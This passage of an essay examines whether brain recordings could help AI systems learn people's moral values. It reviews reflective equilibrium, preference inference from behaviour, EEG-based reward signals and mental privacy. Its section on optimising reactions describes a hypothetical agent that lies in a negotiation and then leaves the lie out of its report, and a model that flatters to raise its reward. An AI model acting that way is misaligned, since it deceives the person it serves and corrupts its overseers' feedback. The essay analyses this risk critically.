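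His criticism is persuasive against arguments based on where brain activity occurs, but weaker against experiments that reveal why someone reacts as she does. Suppose Lena dislikes Jonas's husband and thinks it is because he is arrogant. If an experiment showed that she reacted much less to equally arrogant men married to women, that would suggest her dislike depends partly on his being married to a man, which she might never have noticed. She would still have to judge for herself that this difference was irrelevant, but she would first have to know about it. A brain recording could help with such a comparison, although her ratings of the two groups of men might reveal the same thing.

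Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems requires a way to tell them from familiar ones and a reason to think that deliberation handles them better, though it doesn't require a judgment about each feature of a case. The elders of Lena's church deliberated at length about love between men, from premises that she now rejects. A value learner that always favored reasoning over reaction would identify Lena's view correctly, but it would also accept the elders' conclusion over the reaction of a churchgoer who felt, without being able to say why, that the elders were being cruel.

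### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of how people arrive at considered moral views is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles. When they conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. Rawls left out judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or stand to gain from the answer. Norman Daniels later defended a wider version in which the person also considers background theories, including scientific explanations of why she makes those judgments.

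When Lena left the church, she still judged relationships like Jonas's to be wrong. She had also come to believe that adults may love whoever they like if nobody gets hurt. These views conflicted, so she thought about where her judgment had come from, about the couples she knew, and about the arguments her pastor had given. She eventually gave up the judgment and kept the principle.

Later she heard that a lecturer was sleeping with one of his students. Her principle seemed to allow it, but it made her uneasy. After thinking about the power that lecturers have over their students, she kept her negative judgment and changed the principle. On a brain scan, this discomfort might have looked the same as her discomfort in the first case, which she had rejected.

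Singer objects to treating moral intuitions as data. He argues that a scientific theory has to explain observations, whereas a moral theory tells people what they ought to do, and that the best moral theory might reject every common intuition. The wider version of reflective equilibrium allows for this, but Singer thinks a method that permits any result is close to empty. Folke Tersman, whose reply Berker discusses, answers that the wider version can take account of evidence that some intuitions are unreliable.

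This objection matters less for value learning than for moral philosophy, because a value learner is supposed to find out what Lena holds after reflection, even if that view is false. A harder problem for value learning is that reflection has no fixed route or end point. Lena might have reached a different view if she had met the lecturer's student before she met Jonas, or if she had thought for another year. Her present brain state may therefore not contain the answer. Engineers could give her arguments and facts to reflect on and then ask what she had concluded, but this would also influence her conclusion.

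### Values and errors in the same behaviour

Engineers might hope to avoid these difficulties by inferring Lena's values from what she does. This is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and works out what goals would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone is not enough. They write a person's behaviour as:

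π = p(R)

The reward function R gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p is the way she turns those values into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. The policy π is what she does in every possible situation. The system can observe π but has to infer both p and R.

Lena left Jonas's wedding early. She may have wanted to stay and support him, and leaving was a lapse brought on by disgust. Or she may disapprove of the marriage, and her lapse was coming at all, because she finds it hard to refuse an invitation. More observations could rule out particular explanations like these, but any set of values can be combined with some planner, meaning a way of turning values into actions, to produce exactly the behaviour that the system observed. This remains true even if the system knows what Lena would do in every situation.

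The mistake could have serious consequences. Whatever the system chooses to do on Lena's behalf, she could hold values under which that choice falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible choice does.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd.

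| What Lena values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of what to do in every situation |
| Whatever she does is worth 1, and anything else 0 | She picks the action with the highest value |
| Whatever she does is worth −1, and anything else 0 | She picks the action with the lowest value |

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every adequate explanation must reproduce. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would also have to specify her biases in detail.

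A system that prefers simple explanations can't even distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Suppose that Lena stays at the wedding. She might value staying at 2 and leaving at −1 and pick the higher value, or value staying at −2 and leaving at 1 and pick the lower. Reversing both the values and the rule adds almost nothing to the program, so the system would have no reason to think that she wished Jonas well rather than ill.

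One objection is that people describe others in terms of goals because it makes behaviour simpler to predict. Anyone who knows that each ice hockey team wants to score in the other's goal can predict what will happen when the teams change ends. This is a fair reason to expect a good model of behaviour to include goals, but the division that makes prediction easiest may not separate values from mistakes where people would. A system could predict that Lena looks away when two men kiss without classifying this as a value or a mistake. The proof also relies on an informal notion of a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex.

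People nevertheless judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what someone is likely to value and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback also have to make them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that such training always assumes some model of how people's preferences arise, and that a poor model can lead the system to learn the wrong goals. They tested whether people could be influenced to express preferences the way a chosen model predicts. Success would make the training data fit the model better, but it wouldn't show that the model was right about what people value.

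Lena could supply the missing assumption herself by saying that her disgust is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this settles the matter, because people overlook their own biases, and what they say they value can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They also describe reflective equilibrium as underdefined and disputed. These are good reasons to ask Lena several times and in different ways, but not to trust her disgust over her answer, since a reaction can also change with the circumstances.

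### Which brain state counts as valuing

Brain data might help when behaviour doesn't show what a person wants, because it contains information about how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has an excellent hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. She decides to match his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, believes from his confidence that he will win, and wants to flatter him by losing. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet.

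If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read her code to learn what she wanted. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and match the bet if it was below a half. This would work as long as the variable called "cards" really stood for the cards, but the parts of a brain have no such labels.

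Neuroscientists can work out some of the names by experiment. They could vary Alice's cards and Bob's manner separately and see which brain activity changed with each. Such evidence could rule out the most absurd explanations of Lena's behaviour, such as the fixed list, by showing that her choices depend on the outcomes she expects. This is an advantage over observing behaviour alone.

A perfect brain scanner would not settle what Lena values, because engineers could agree about every measurement and still define valuing differently. Suppose that when Lena sees Jonas kiss his husband, the scanner finds a burst of disgust, a low overall value for watching them, and a control process that keeps the disgust from affecting how she treats them. Engineers who define valuing as the first reaction would conclude that she disapproves and hides it. Those who define it as the overall value would conclude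 that she would rather be elsewhere, which is true but isn't a moral view. Those who define it as what she endorses on reflection would conclude that she approves and that the disgust gets in her way.

The online essay *Neuroscience and Alignment* is more optimistic. Its author hopes that the brain contains "clean values or generators of values" that researchers could study in isolation, which would make value learning a scientific problem that needs little philosophy. A commenter replied that researchers would first have to decide what they were looking for. Another compared moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole perfectly but would change shape in a different one. The author answered that finding out what determines a person's values is still a technical problem, however hard. That seems right about how Lena acquired her disgust and what sustains it, but a complete explanation of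 both would not settle whether the disgust is one of her values.

The brain may also have no separate part that contains a person's values. "Values" could be a description that other people apply to the whole pattern of how she feels, reasons and acts, much as they might call her a loyal friend. A decoder could still learn to predict how people would apply that description, but it would need their judgments as labels.

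Engineers could add assumptions about what values are like, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs, and look for the most stable evaluations in the brain. This would give the wrong answer for Lena, because she has felt the disgust since childhood and has approved of relationships like Jonas's only since she left the church.

Armstrong later proposed a more promising approach. As *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes it, a system would collect a person's "partial preferences", the simple comparisons she makes within her own mental model of a situation. It would then combine them from the top down, starting with her preferences about her other preferences, so Lena's wish that her disgust not count would take priority over the disgust.

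This gives the right answer about Jonas, but only because it assumes that what a person endorses takes priority over what she merely feels. The assumption is reasonable and fits the idea of a considered moral view, but it does not come from the brain data. Engineers who accept it already have a good reason to ask Lena what she thinks, though a recording could help them notice when to ask.

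## AI systems trained or steered by brain signals

Engineers have begun to build systems that learn from brain recordings. Most of these systems are trained on simpler targets than values, such as whether a person notices an error, likes a picture or finds a sentence cheerful, so their designers don't have to decide which brain state counts as a value. Proposals to teach AI moral values from brain recordings are more ambitious and have much less evidence behind them.

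### A brain signal as part of the reward

Donoso calls one such proposal reinforcement learning from human brain. Annotators would rate a chatbot's answers, as they do now, while a device recorded their brain activity. Developers would then train the chatbot to maximise:

J = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a user's message and y is the chatbot's answer. The reward model's score for that answer is r(x, y). B(x, y) is a number derived from a brain signal linked to value, and α sets how much it counts. The last term compares the probability the chatbot now gives an answer with the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the earlier probability. E is the average over many messages and answers. With α = 0, the formula describes ordinary training from ratings.

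Donoso expects that adding EEG to existing rating sessions would cost little. But EEG poorly records activity in the suggested sources of B (the ventral striatum, the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex), so annotators might have to work in an fMRI scanner instead.

Most values of B would also be estimates, because a chatbot produces far more answers during training than anyone can read. A second model would have to predict the brain signal from the message and the answer. It could learn how annotators usually react, but it could only estimate how Lena would react to an answer she hadn't read.

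A more cautious version uses brain signals of confidence to weight the person's ratings, so that hesitant ratings count for less. The person's verdict remains the label, but difficult moral questions, where careful people hesitate most, would also count for less. Donoso's paper is theoretical and tests none of these options.

Some researchers hope to work without labels. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a plan to collect a very large number of brain recordings, let a learning algorithm find "value spaces" in them, and insert these into AI models. An algorithm might well find stable patterns, but someone would still have to decide which of them represented values.

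### How a brain comes to have values

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, wants to know how the brain produces values. His theory, described in the magazine Asterisk, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and hippocampus, and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards and reflexes that determine what the rest of the brain learns to pursue.

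The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a wedding, yet people feel ashamed in front of colleagues and happy at weddings. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link such concepts to innate responses. Each circuit learns to predict a particular response from the person's thoughts. Babies laugh when they sense a little danger but are basically safe, as in tickling. A circuit that learns to predict laughter can later respond to a joke about tax law, because the joke has the same mixture of threat and safety.

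On this account, Lena's disgust at seeing Jonas kiss his husband could come from a circuit that learned in childhood to predict disgust whenever her pastor talked about same-sex couples. The circuit might keep making that prediction long after she stopped believing him. An explanation like this would show engineers where a reaction came from, which a decoder can't do.

It would not tell them which reactions to copy, since the same machinery presumably produced Lena's gladness at the wedding. The theory is also far from confirmed. The article cites some supporting evidence, including a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places most of the innate machinery. But Byrnes has not fully worked out the circuits for specific social instincts. The theory's use for AI safety also depends on his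 expectation that developers will eventually build systems that learn continuously from a built-in source of reward, as he thinks brains do. According to the article, the theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough.

### Wrong goals and wrong methods

Working systems mostly rely on the error-related potential, a brief change in EEG voltage when a person sees something go wrong. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this response is automatic, so people can give feedback without interrupting what they are doing. Earlier systems typically treated it as a yes-or-no signal, and many needed recalibrating for each user. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a robot that instead receives a continuous reward, based on the estimated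 probability that the person watching has perceived an error. The robot adds this to its task reward, which leads it to keep safer clearances in the paper's example.

In September 2026 KAIST, a South Korean research university, announced Neural Value Alignment, a system developed with Microsoft Research Asia that tries to identify what an AI got wrong, not just that something went wrong. The researchers recorded EEG from people while they watched an AI perform tasks. The brain responded differently when the AI had misunderstood the goal, when it had the right goal but used an unexpected method, and when both were wrong. The researchers trained a decoder to tell these cases apart. If the decoder detects a wrong method, the AI keeps the goal and changes its actions. If it detects a wrong goal, the AI searches again for what the person wants.

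In a simulation, an AI that received both kinds of signal adapted faster when a person's goal suddenly changed than an AI that received only one kind or relied on behaviour alone. This is evidence that the distinction is useful to an AI that receives it. The simulation doesn't show how well the complete system would work with a real person's noisy EEG, and KAIST's announcement gives no figure for the decoder's accuracy.

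The distinction is attractive for moral questions too. Lena's considered view of her colleague is that he had a good goal, stopping a theft, and chose a bad method, going to the manager first. But the signals in this system are prediction errors, which measure surprise. A reward prediction error is the reward a person receives minus the reward she expected:

δ = r − r(expected)

Suppose Lena has known for years that her colleague informs on people, and she rates his conduct at −3. If she expected −3, the prediction error δ is 0, and the system would detect no objection. If a man she considers selfish gives away his coat, δ could be large even though she admires what he did. The "value" in Neural Value Alignment is a person's goal in a task, and an AI can serve that goal perfectly while doing something the person thinks is wrong.

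### Agreement in conversation

A chatbot would need to detect such signals during ordinary conversation. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tried to use a decoder from a laboratory task in a conversation. Two men watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump brought it acceptably closer to a target. Decoders trained on their EEG distinguished good jumps from bad ones with accuracies of 67.4% and 64.1%. Accuracies above 56.2% were significantly better than chance.

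The men then talked with an AI that completed sentences about pictures. Some endings were predictable, such as onions going into the soup, and others were odd, such as a woman tasting mould in hers. The researchers ran each man's decoder continuously but saw no response clearly tied to the final words. The output rose and fell all the time, and did the same when they ran the decoder continuously on the cursor data it had learned from. They did not run a statistical test.

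One problem is that the decoder had learned to classify short stretches of EEG that began at a known moment, and those moments aren't marked in conversation. Mihić Zidar and colleagues also suspect that a jump in the wrong direction and an unlikely word cause different kinds of surprise. Neither kind is the same as disapproval. "Agreement" here means that a word fitted the man's expectations, so even a perfect decoder of it would react to an unexpected compliment and might miss a familiar insult. The experiment had only two participants, so it can't show that the transfer is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that a decoder calibrated on a quick game would recognise moral disagreement in speech.

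A different decoder, trained on subtraction problems to detect mental effort, did better. Its output tended to rise as two other men played an increasingly hard spelling contest with an AI, and the rise was significant in one of them. Effort lasts for minutes, so the decoder doesn't have to pick out a single moment. Such a decoder could help a chatbot detect that Lena finds a question hard, but not what she thinks the answer is.

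### Satisfaction with pictures

The most impressive accuracy so far comes from *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Ten people each looked at 130 pictures that an AI had made from written prompts, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder, which had already learned general features of EEG from a large collection of other recordings, predicted the answer from EEG with 80.7% accuracy. A simpler method, the support vector machine, reached 77.9%.

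The 80.7% accuracy is hard to compare with what a chatbot would achieve, partly because of which trials were counted. Participants rated each picture twice, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two ratings differed, because ambivalent people don't produce a clear signal. That is reasonable for training, but a working system would have to handle ambivalent people too, and moral questions probably produce more ambivalence than pictures of ice cubes. If a quarter of all reactions were ambivalent and the decoder could only guess at those, its overall accuracy would fall to about 73%.

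The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers divided the trials between training and testing. EEG drifts over a session, so neighbouring trials resemble each other regardless of satisfaction. If neighbouring trials were split between the training and test sets, a decoder could gain accuracy from that resemblance. Training on early blocks and testing on later ones would be stricter.

The decoder might also have detected which button people were about to press. It used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press, which excludes the movement itself, but people can start preparing a movement more than a second in advance. Zhang and colleagues report two results that are fairly good evidence against this explanation. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press and then declined, whereas preparation should become easier to detect as the press approaches. Electrodes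 over the brain's movement areas also contributed least. Eye movements are harder to rule out, because someone counting coins in a faulty picture looks around it differently, and the paper describes no step for removing signals from the eyes. Accuracy was still 75.9% without the frontal electrodes, which lie nearest the eyes, so eye movements are unlikely to account for all of it.

The researchers then used a decoder to steer a picture generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a second AI compared the picture with the prompt, rewrote the prompt to fix any faults, and had the generator try again, up to five times. Five people judged the results. With GPT-4o's generator, they were satisfied with 65% of the first pictures and 92% of the final ones. With the older Stable Diffusion XL, the figures were 3% and 28%.

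The brain signal may have contributed little to these gains. The EEG determined only whether the system tried again, and the AI that rewrote the prompts could detect a missing coin without it. Zhang and colleagues compared the final pictures only with the first ones. To isolate the effect of the EEG, they would need to compare the final pictures with ones produced by the same number of rewrites without EEG, or by a system in which the second AI determined when to stop. They attribute the steady improvement between rounds to the EEG, but repeated correction by a competent AI would also produce it.

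Zhang and colleagues intend the interface for people who can't easily speak or press buttons, for example because of motor neurone disease. It is better justified for these users than for Lena, who can just be asked, because even an imperfect reading is valuable if the alternative is no answer.

### What the recording adds to the text

Whether a brain recording is worth having depends on what a system could already work out without it. Let V be the person's view, T the text together with everything else the system knows about her, and B the brain recording. The quantity that matters is the conditional mutual information:

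I(V; B | T) = H(V | T) − H(V | T, B)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(V | T) is the system's uncertainty about her view given only the text, and H(V | T, B) is its uncertainty given both the text and the recording.

Suppose the text and Lena's earlier answers imply an 80% chance that she will approve of a statement. The uncertainty is then 0.72 bits. A decoder that is right 60% of the time, whether she approves or disapproves, reduces it only to 0.70 bits. The chance that she approves rises to 86% if the decoder indicates approval and falls to 73% if it indicates disapproval. The system's best guess is "approves" in both cases, and only a decoder that was right more than 80% of the time could change it. The weaker decoder might still help a chatbot choose when to ask her, since a reading of disapproval raises the chance that she disapproves from 20% to 27%.

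An experiment in *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) comes closest to measuring this gain. It used existing EEG from 12 people who had read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. A language model judged which of two sentences was more positive, using the text alone, the text with the EEG, or the text with random numbers.

| Input | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
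|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The EEG improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points over text alone, and the random numbers lowered it, so the improvement did not come merely from giving the model more input. A stricter control would have paired each sentence with real EEG from a different sentence, because random numbers lack the structure of an EEG recording.

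But the correct answers came from a public collection of labelled reviews and were the same for every reader. The readers had to identify the sentiment of each sentence, not say whether they liked it. Since the label depends only on the sentence, H(V | T) is zero for a model that understands the text perfectly, and I(V; B | T) must be zero as well. The EEG could help only because these models, with 8 billion parameters each, misread some of the sentences, a weakness that a better language model might not have.

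Predicting each reader's own verdicts with and without the recording would be a better test, as long as the prediction without it came from the strongest available language model. Engineers could measure the gain by averaging, over new verdicts:

log₂ p(v | t, b) − log₂ p(v | t)

The information gain from a brain recording is positive when the recording raises the probability that the system gives to the verdict the reader reached. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gains about 0.5 bits, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 loses about 0.7 bits. The researchers could ask for the verdict a week later to learn about the reader's considered views.

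The choice of moments to test also matters. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that implicit feedback in general contains no definite negative examples and does not capture a random sample of people or moments. A calm recording might mean that Lena approved, or that she was thinking about something else. If she wears the headset only at work, the system will learn little about how she judges her family.

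### Moral brain data in language models

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to apply brain-signal training to moral judgment, in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. Using scans from research by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which people read about deliberate and accidental wrongs, they trained language models to predict the brain activity from the stories. They hoped the models would process moral material more like the human brain and get better at moral judgment.

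The researchers measured similarity to the brain with a brain score, the correlation between brain activity predicted from a model's internal states and the actual activity in scans held back from training. For the largest model, the average score was 0.271 before any tuning and 0.273 after tuning on both brain data and ETHICS, a set of questions about everyday right and wrong. The scores of two smaller models fell slightly. Scores were no higher in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control. This suggests that the scores reflected something general about reading a story.

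Accuracy on ETHICS did not reliably improve either. One model averaged 59% on the standard test after training on ETHICS alone and 62% with the brain data added. The largest model averaged 64% without the brain data and 53% with it. Results varied so much between runs that neither difference is strong evidence that the brain data had an effect.

The failure is weak evidence against the general idea. The models were small even for 2024, with between 108 million and 864 million parameters, and their designs were several years old. There was also little brain data. A larger model with more scans might do better. But even a completely successful model would predict only how readers' brains typically respond to a story. Because that prediction depends on the text alone, it could not reveal that Lena, unlike most readers, thinks the accused woman did nothing wrong.

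Language models learn much about morality without any brain data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each moral concern, such as care or loyalty, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over short descriptions of relevant acts and subtracted its average activity for other descriptions. The difference was a direction in the model's internal space. They measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction, and the models separated the concerns in a way that matched human labels. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along one of these directions, its moral answers shifted predictably, so the model was using the information.

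The models developed this separation while learning to predict ordinary text, so a brain decoder that identifies whether a story is about loyalty or sanctity adds little to what a value learner already has. However, Yu and colleagues compared the models with what people in general see in a post, which doesn't show how well a model can predict where an individual reader will disagree.

Karpov and colleagues wanted to use fMRI to make a model's concepts more human-like, but asking people questions is a cheaper way to do this. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked people how similar various actions were and how moral. Simulated agents then had to learn the morality scores by trial and error. In each round, an agent chose one of ten actions, drawn from a set of 50, and received a reward based on that action's score.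 Agents whose sense of similarity was closer to people's learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. For example, an agent that treats stealing sweets as similar to stealing money needs only one penalty to learn to avoid both.

### When a system optimises a reaction

A reading of someone's reaction may become less trustworthy once a system is rewarded for changing that reading, because the system will tend to find cases where the reading is good but the outcome is not.

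For example, suppose a picture from Zhang and colleagues' generator never improves, the viewer stays dissatisfied, and the decoder mistakes dissatisfaction for satisfaction 19% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five readings wrongly ends the process is 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65%. The decoder would accept most such pictures because each reading gives it another chance to make a mistake.

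Harada and Oseki used their decoder's output to train an older language model, GPT-2, to write more positive reviews. Given the opening of a scornful review, "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", the trained model continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the film. This counts as a success because the experiment aimed for positivity, but the same training would have been a failure if the aim had been an honest opinion.

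A perfectly accurate decoder would not remove the problem. Suppose Lena asks a chatbot whether she has neglected a sick friend, and she has. An honest answer gets a score of 1.0 from the reward model and a brain signal of −0.5, because it hurts. A soothing answer gets 0.7 and 0.4. In Donoso's formula, leaving aside the penalty for drift, the honest answer wins only if α is below one third. The decoder is right that Lena feels worse after the honest answer, but a month later she may be glad she got it.

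An AI agent that acts on Lena's behalf would have more ways to raise its score. Suppose it lies to her lodger about other offers during a negotiation, then tells her about it. She dislikes the lie, and the agent's reward falls. The agent could respond by no longer lying, but it could also describe the lie more gently, or begin with tiny exaggerations and let her get used to them, since reactions such as disgust fade with repetition. It could also leave the lie out of its report, because her brain responds only to what she finds out. All of these would improve the brain reading, but only the first would treat the lodger better. Leaving the lie out may well be the easiest for the agent to learn.

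The drift penalty in Donoso's formula offers limited protection. It discourages answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, but a tactful summary that omits one fact is ordinary text. Donoso favours training on recorded data instead of live reactions, which would prevent the agent from adjusting to Lena minute by minute, but the agent could still learn what kinds of report produce a good predicted signal.

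Engineers could reduce the danger by not rewarding the system for Lena's brain readings. They could use signs of discomfort only to decide when to show her a full account of what the agent did and ask for her verdict. They could also keep some recordings out of training as a check. If her reactions improved while independent reviewers found more deception, the system would probably have learned to manage her feelings.

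### Consent and mental privacy

Lena chooses what her ratings reveal. She can skip an answer about Jonas's marriage, or rate it by the view she endorses, but she may not be able to keep herself from feeling a flicker of disgust as she reads it. Donoso describes brain data as automatic and unfiltered, and calls for strong protections for freedom of thought, stricter consent procedures, and clear rules on who owns the recordings. People who agreed to take part in medical or scientific studies did not, by doing so, agree to train commercial AI, so Donoso argues that this new use requires a fresh assessment of the risks.

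Zhang and colleagues note that their decoder extracts only a coarse signal of satisfaction, and they call for safeguards against unauthorised decoding of private states. The stored recording, however, contains more than the decoder extracts. Donoso considers it an advantage of brain data that future discoveries could make it possible to extract new signals from existing recordings. But this also means that nobody can tell the person wearing the headset what she is agreeing to reveal. She might consent to having her recording used to decode whether she likes a picture, and years later a company could search the same file for how she reacted to two men kissing.
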